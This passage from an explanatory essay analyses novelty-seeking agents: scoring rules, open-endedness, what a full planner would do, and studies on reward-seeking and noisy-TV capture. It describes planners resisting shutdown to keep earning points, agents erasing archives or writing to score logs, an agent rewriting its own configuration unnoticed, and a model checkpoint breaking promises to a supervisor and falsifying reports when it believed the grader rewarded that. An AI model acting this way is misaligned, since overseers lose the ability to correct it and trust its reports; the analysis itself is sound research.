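(1 − A's share of the history) × u(A),

where u(A) is a fixed positive number. This is the fatigue model of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues with fatigue at full strength. Consistency holds in this model because one minus A's share is the number of other outputs divided by the length of the history. Adding an A to g and a B to h changes only the lengths, so both values shrink by the same factor.

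A count bonus can also violate consistency. Suppose the bonus is 3/√N for A and 2/√N for B, where N counts occurrences including the new one. Another A after AAAA earns 1.34, while another B after BAAA earns 1.41, so B is better. After one more A in the first history and one more B in the second, the scores are 1.22 and 1.15, so A is better.

These axioms describe what Dolgopolov and colleagues call "myopic, instantaneous preferences", which do not take future choices into account. A full planner's choices can therefore appear to violate them even if its scores do not. In the example with the locked door, the full planner passed up the item with the highest immediate score. This problem disappears on the last step of a run because no future scores remain, so every kind of planner should choose the output with the highest immediate score. Payments measured at that point are evidence about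 the scoring rule itself.

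## What can be predicted about novelty-seeking agents

An observer can know a novelty seeker's scoring rule and archive without knowing which output the agent will produce next. Suppose a program can produce any of 1,000 outputs and earns a bonus of 1 the first time it produces each one. Over 100 steps, every sequence of 100 different outputs earns the maximum total. If the program breaks ties at random, the observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the first output but can be sure that no output will repeat within those 100 steps.

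This prediction about the pattern is more informative over a long run than a short one. A program that chose its outputs at random would avoid repeats 96% of the time over ten steps, but only 0.6% of the time over 100. Ten different outputs are therefore hardly any evidence of novelty seeking, while 100 are good evidence against random choice.

### Novelty relative to an observer

An agent's outputs can all be new relative to its archive and still be what an observer expects. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats a number, so it earns a first-visit bonus at every step, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict each number.

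Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by the observer's standard. The observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs or programs, and uses those seen up to time t to predict the artifact at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the expected error of this prediction. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

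- Novelty: for every t and every T after it, there is a still later time T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops learning at time t will always meet artifacts that are harder to predict.
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Having seen more of the past always helps.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned the noise's distribution, because its prediction error then stops growing. If the television instead jumps between unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

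Whether a system's output counts as novel and learnable depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but can't learn from them, an engineering student finds them novel and can learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft may find nothing new. The result also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

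### The unpredictability argument

In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition and argue that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable. The novelty condition implies that someone whose knowledge stops at time t will always find some later artifacts less predictable, so a safety test at time t may not cover what the system produces afterwards. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an observer can at least expect high-reward trajectories to be more likely than low-reward ones, because the reward function is fixed. Sheth and colleagues write that open-ended AI "lacks such a stabilizing objective".

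The novelty condition concerns an observer who has stopped learning, so the definition leaves open whether continuous monitoring can keep up with an open-ended system. Suppose the prediction error is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. Both conditions hold, and the error grows without limit for distant artifacts, but an observer who keeps watching always predicts the next artifact with an error of 1. If instead ℓ(t, T) = T² − t², both conditions still hold, but the error for the next artifact is 2t + 1, which grows even for an observer who never stops learning.

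A system can meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and still have a fixed objective. One of their examples is AlphaGo, a Go-playing system whose successive strategies kept beating experts who had studied the earlier ones. AlphaGo's objective throughout training was to win at Go, and an expert could predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves. A fixed novelty score can work in the same way. The program with 1,000 outputs has a single utility function on trajectories, and an observer who knows that function can predict that the program won't repeat itself. Hughes and colleagues say only that open-ended systems "often lack well-defined objectives".

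The argument is stronger for systems that can rewrite their own instructions. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, a software agent, set up a nightly job that added instructions to its configuration file, and that nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Its original instructions would not have been enough to predict what it did later.

A fixed objective also does not make a system safe. Harmful outputs may be just as novel as harmless ones, so knowing that a system maximises novelty gives little reason to expect harmless outputs. Sheth and colleagues' advice to keep testing such systems while they run is therefore sound, even if their claim about objectives is too broad. They also suggest limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last, which should make the next one easier to predict whatever the objective is.

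### What a full planner would do

Some predictions follow from the scoring rule if the agent is a capable full planner. They assume that it sees its archive, predicts the results of its actions correctly, and maximises its undiscounted total score over a fixed number of steps. They also assume that the archive is permanent, nobody changes the rule, and each new output earns 1.

Such a planner leaves an exhausted region when it can gain points by moving. Suppose another region holds n new outputs and is d steps away, and entering it deducts c points from the planner's score. With T steps left, where T is at least d, the planner can make the smaller of n and T − d new outputs there, so it goes if that number is greater than c. If n = 20 and d = 3, a planner with ten steps left would accept a deduction of less than 7 points. With four steps left it would accept less than 1, and with three it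 would accept none.

Under a count bonus, the old region never becomes completely worthless. Ten more repeats of an output the planner has already made 100 times earn 0.97 points, so with ten steps left, the most points the planner would give up for access falls from 7 to about 6.

The planner would also give up points for information. Suppose one of two doors leads to five new outputs, the other leads to none, and there is time to try only one. Guessing earns 2.5 points on average and knowing the right door earns 5, so a map showing the right door is worth up to 2.5 points.

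If the planner is shut down, it loses the points for every new output it could still have made. With ten steps left and seven new outputs within reach, it would give up up to 7 points to keep running. Once no new outputs are within reach, it is indifferent to being shut down. This indifference depends on the scoring rule. Under a count bonus, a planner that has repeated A 100 times can still earn 8.3 points by repeating it 100 more times. With a windowed archive, the planner may never run out of new outputs, because old ones count as new again once they leave the window.

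A different scoring rule can give the planner a reason to stop. If the designer scores average novelty per output, a planner that has made three new outputs has an average of 1, and a repeat would lower it to 0.75. This planner satisfies the VNM axioms as well as the others do, so coherence alone does not imply that an agent will try to keep running.

### Real and recorded novelty

How an agent treats its archive depends on whether its utility function counts what it has produced or what the software has recorded. The production utility gives a trajectory one point for each output the agent has not made before. The record utility adds up the scores that the software calculates from the stored archive. If only new outputs change the archive, the two utilities are equal for every trajectory.

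Now suppose the agent can spend a step erasing its archive. It knows only the melodies A and B, and it has five steps:

| Trajectory | Production utility | Record utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, erase, A, B | 2 | 4 |

The agent has a reason to erase the archive only under the record utility, where it would give up as many as 2 points to do so. It would give up none under the production utility, because erasing the archive gains it nothing.

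An agent with the production utility may also have an incentive to protect its archive if it has no other memory. Suppose there are three melodies, the agent has composed A, and two steps remain. With the archive, it composes B and C for 2 points. Without the archive, it must pick two of the three blindly and expects 4/3 points, so it would give up to 2/3 of a point to keep the archive intact.

An agent could raise its recorded score by erasing archived points or, if the score is a nearest-neighbour distance, by moving them away from its next output. If it can write to the score log, it could enter high scores directly and would not need to produce anything new.

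Both utilities give every trajectory a fixed number, provided the trajectory includes what happened to the archive file, so both satisfy the VNM axioms. Without tampering, the same-archive test cannot distinguish them either. An experimenter could tell them apart by deleting A from the archive of an agent that remembers composing A and knows about the deletion. The agent would compose A again under the record utility but not under the production utility. The SOFE agents headed for the one location their altered counts showed as unvisited, but this does not show which utility they had, because an agent with no other record of its past would go there under either.

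### Evidence of reward-seeking

An agent that never gets a chance to change its archive in training behaves the same way under both utilities, so its training record does not show which one it has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a similar ambiguity in language models. A model may do what its users and developers want, or what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The researchers use "reward-seeking" to mean acting on beliefs about the grader.

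Their method changes these beliefs and measures the effect. They train two copies of a model on invented articles, manuals and similar documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain feature and another authority, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The grader gap is

(rate of the feature when the grader rewards it) − (rate of the feature when the grader rewards its opposite).

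The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that its users share it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results for four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed in the other two.

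Another test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and the same pattern appeared in a test about falsifying reports. The method also detected a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat its grader. That model's average gap for one style feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, gpt-oss-120b. Similar training raised the gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15.

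These results make it more plausible that training on a novelty score could produce an agent that pursues the recorded score. But none of the experiments involved an archive, and following a grader's supposed taste is much less drastic than altering its records. Højmark and colleagues mention that a reward-seeker might in the limit try to seize the reward process, but did not measure this.

### Old goals and repeated tasks

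An agent may also keep goals from earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal object, and another 96 trained on one and then a second. They then put each agent in new mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects with 100 runs per pair.

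Brown and Young tested whether these choices were coherent by fitting a score for each object, separately for each agent, to three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The training did not require the agents to have such orderly preferences between unfamiliar objects.

The features of an agent's first goal object kept some of their value after it trained on the second, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's other feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from training history. They fitted it only to agents with one training stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

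By analogy, an agent that learns to fetch red crosses and then trains on a novelty bonus may still go out of its way for red crosses. If so, a planner that maximises only novelty would be a poor model of that agent. The study rewarded agents only for reaching fixed objects, so it did not test this case. It also used only one kind of maze, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent.

Telling an agent to be curious is not enough to make it a novelty maximiser. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the small language model Qwen3-4B tools for reading and writing files and told it to explore and set its own tasks. A file served as its long-term memory. When the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result but not the task, it often set itself the same task in the next run. It also tended to read the same files repeatedly.

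These repeats are compatible with novelty-seeking, since an agent with a faulty archive can't know what it has already done. Asking the model to record each task with its action and outcome produced the most varied tasks. JAMEL avoids this failure because its memory grows at every step, whether or not the agent decides to record anything.

Poor memory does not fully explain the agent's choice of tasks. When it chose its own, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs that check for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such tasks are common in the model's training data. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice but did not save the request, so the effect soon faded. The study does not report how often these behaviours occurred, and the model had no novelty reward and probably no training in setting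 tasks.

The planner's predictions also assume that it foresees the results of its actions correctly. Keller and colleagues found that practising inside an inaccurate model can be harmful. They trained policies for a task inside a frozen world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and then continued training them in the real environment. In their crafting game, increasing practice from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved initial performance but slowed later learning. With 500,000 updates, later learning was much worse and initial performance no better. In a simulated walking task, more practice helped both. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may represent familiar states well but the steps needed for further progress badly. A novelty seeker that planned with such a model could misjudge the regions it had not yet explored.

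### Capture by random noise

If the archive records observations, a source of random noise can keep producing new ones, so an agent may keep watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem and often treat it as a failure of learning. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that watching the noise can also be the best possible behaviour under the score.

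In the example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect the machine or play with it. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display goes dark. If it plays, the display keeps producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Each observation has one of four labels and earns a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the label's count.

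For every run of at least 64 steps, all optimal policies skip the inspection. The dark display keeps giving the same label, while the active display gives a mixture, which scores higher. For example, 64 identical labels earn 14.6 points, but 32 of one label and 16 each of two others earn 23.3. Better planning would not make the agent inspect, because skipping the inspection already maximizes its score. If the agent is scored on information gained about the alarm instead, inspecting is the best choice for every finite run.

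Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much noise reduces exploration in practice. In one experiment, an agent controlled a car in a valley and could also take an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. The table shows four of the seven methods they compared:

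| Method | What it rewards | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | Improvement in the agent's predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| EDT | Distance to the nearest remembered state | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| IDF | Prediction error for features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

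Of these methods, EDT's scoring is the closest to the nearest-neighbour scoring of novelty search. EDT explored more than LPM when there was no noise, but less when noise was added. In a separate test on handwritten digits, EDT kept giving higher rewards to random changes than to a predictable image, while LPM's rewards for both fell to zero. The car experiment had only five runs per method, with standard deviations of up to 15 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

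Random noise often distracts a novelty-seeking agent without trapping it completely. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent using the RND bonus with one that learns to reach specified goals. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with random noise as the other agent did, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. An observer could therefore predict that the RND agent would linger in the noisy room, but would be wrong to expect it to stay there forever.

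### Abandoned frontiers

A frontier is the boundary between the areas an explorer has mapped and those it has not. There is less evidence about agents that leave promising frontiers behind, and the closest comes from mapping robots. *Biasing Frontier-Based Exploration with Saliency Areas* (2025) reports that robots that favour frontiers with high expected information map most of a building quickly, but then have to go back for the less informative frontiers they passed. Robots that always go to the nearest frontier leave less behind but are usually slow. In some experiments, penalizing visits to highly promising frontiers improved the results.

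A robot that always heads for the frontier with the highest value, minus a travel penalty, can permanently abandon a frontier that was worth visiting. Suppose it starts in a corridor with a cupboard one step to the left, worth 1 point, and a large room five steps to the right, worth 10. The penalty is 0.2 points per step. The robot goes to the room and earns 9 points. The cupboard is now six steps away, so going back would lose 1.2 points to gain 1, and the robot never returns. A full planner visits the cupboard first and earns 9.6 points in total. If the cupboard were far enough away, a full planner would skip it too, so abandoning a frontier is not always a mistake.

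In *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026), an agent neglected frontiers for a different reason. Its reward depended only on its current state and was highest near the boundary of familiar territory. The agent moved almost directly to its goal instead of spreading out along the boundary. Because this reward has no archive, the tenth visit to a place gives the same reward as the first, and the agent gains nothing by trying another stretch of the boundary. The result is a reason to use an archive, or the study's own solution of rewarding movement along the boundary, but it does not show that archive-relative agents abandon frontiers.

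### Greedy planners and evolutionary loops

Many real systems choose greedily or use an evolutionary loop, and fewer of the full planner's predictions apply to them:

| Prediction | Full planner | Greedy planner | Evolutionary loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids repeats when new outputs are as easy to make | Yes | Yes | After selection, on average |
| Favours noise that the score counts as new | Yes, if it raises the total | Yes | Yes |
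| Crosses a stretch that scores nothing to reach new outputs | Yes, if the total justifies it | Only by chance | Only if a mutation crosses it in one jump |
| Pays now for access later | Yes | No | No |
| Acts to keep running | While it has more to gain | No | No |
| Erases its archive to raise later scores | With the record utility | No | No |

A greedy planner leaves an exhausted region if the next step outside it scores more than staying. If the way out passes through familiar states, every available step scores zero and the planner has no reason to prefer any of them. The planner would erase its archive only if it could erase and score in the same step.

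Selection in an evolutionary loop can produce results that look planned, even though the loop does no planning. Altered copies often behave much like their parents, so many new candidates are close to repeats. Selection removes these, which moves the population into new areas. A lineage can cross a long distance if each candidate along the way is novel enough to survive, but selection removes a low-scoring candidate even if its descendants would have scored high.

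Archive tampering could still arise in such a loop without foresight. Suppose the candidates are programs that can write to the scoring system's files. If a mutation makes a candidate delete archive entries similar to itself before it is scored, that candidate will look unusually novel and leave more offspring. Candidates that cannot write to the archive, such as the maze controllers of early novelty search, cannot evolve this behaviour.
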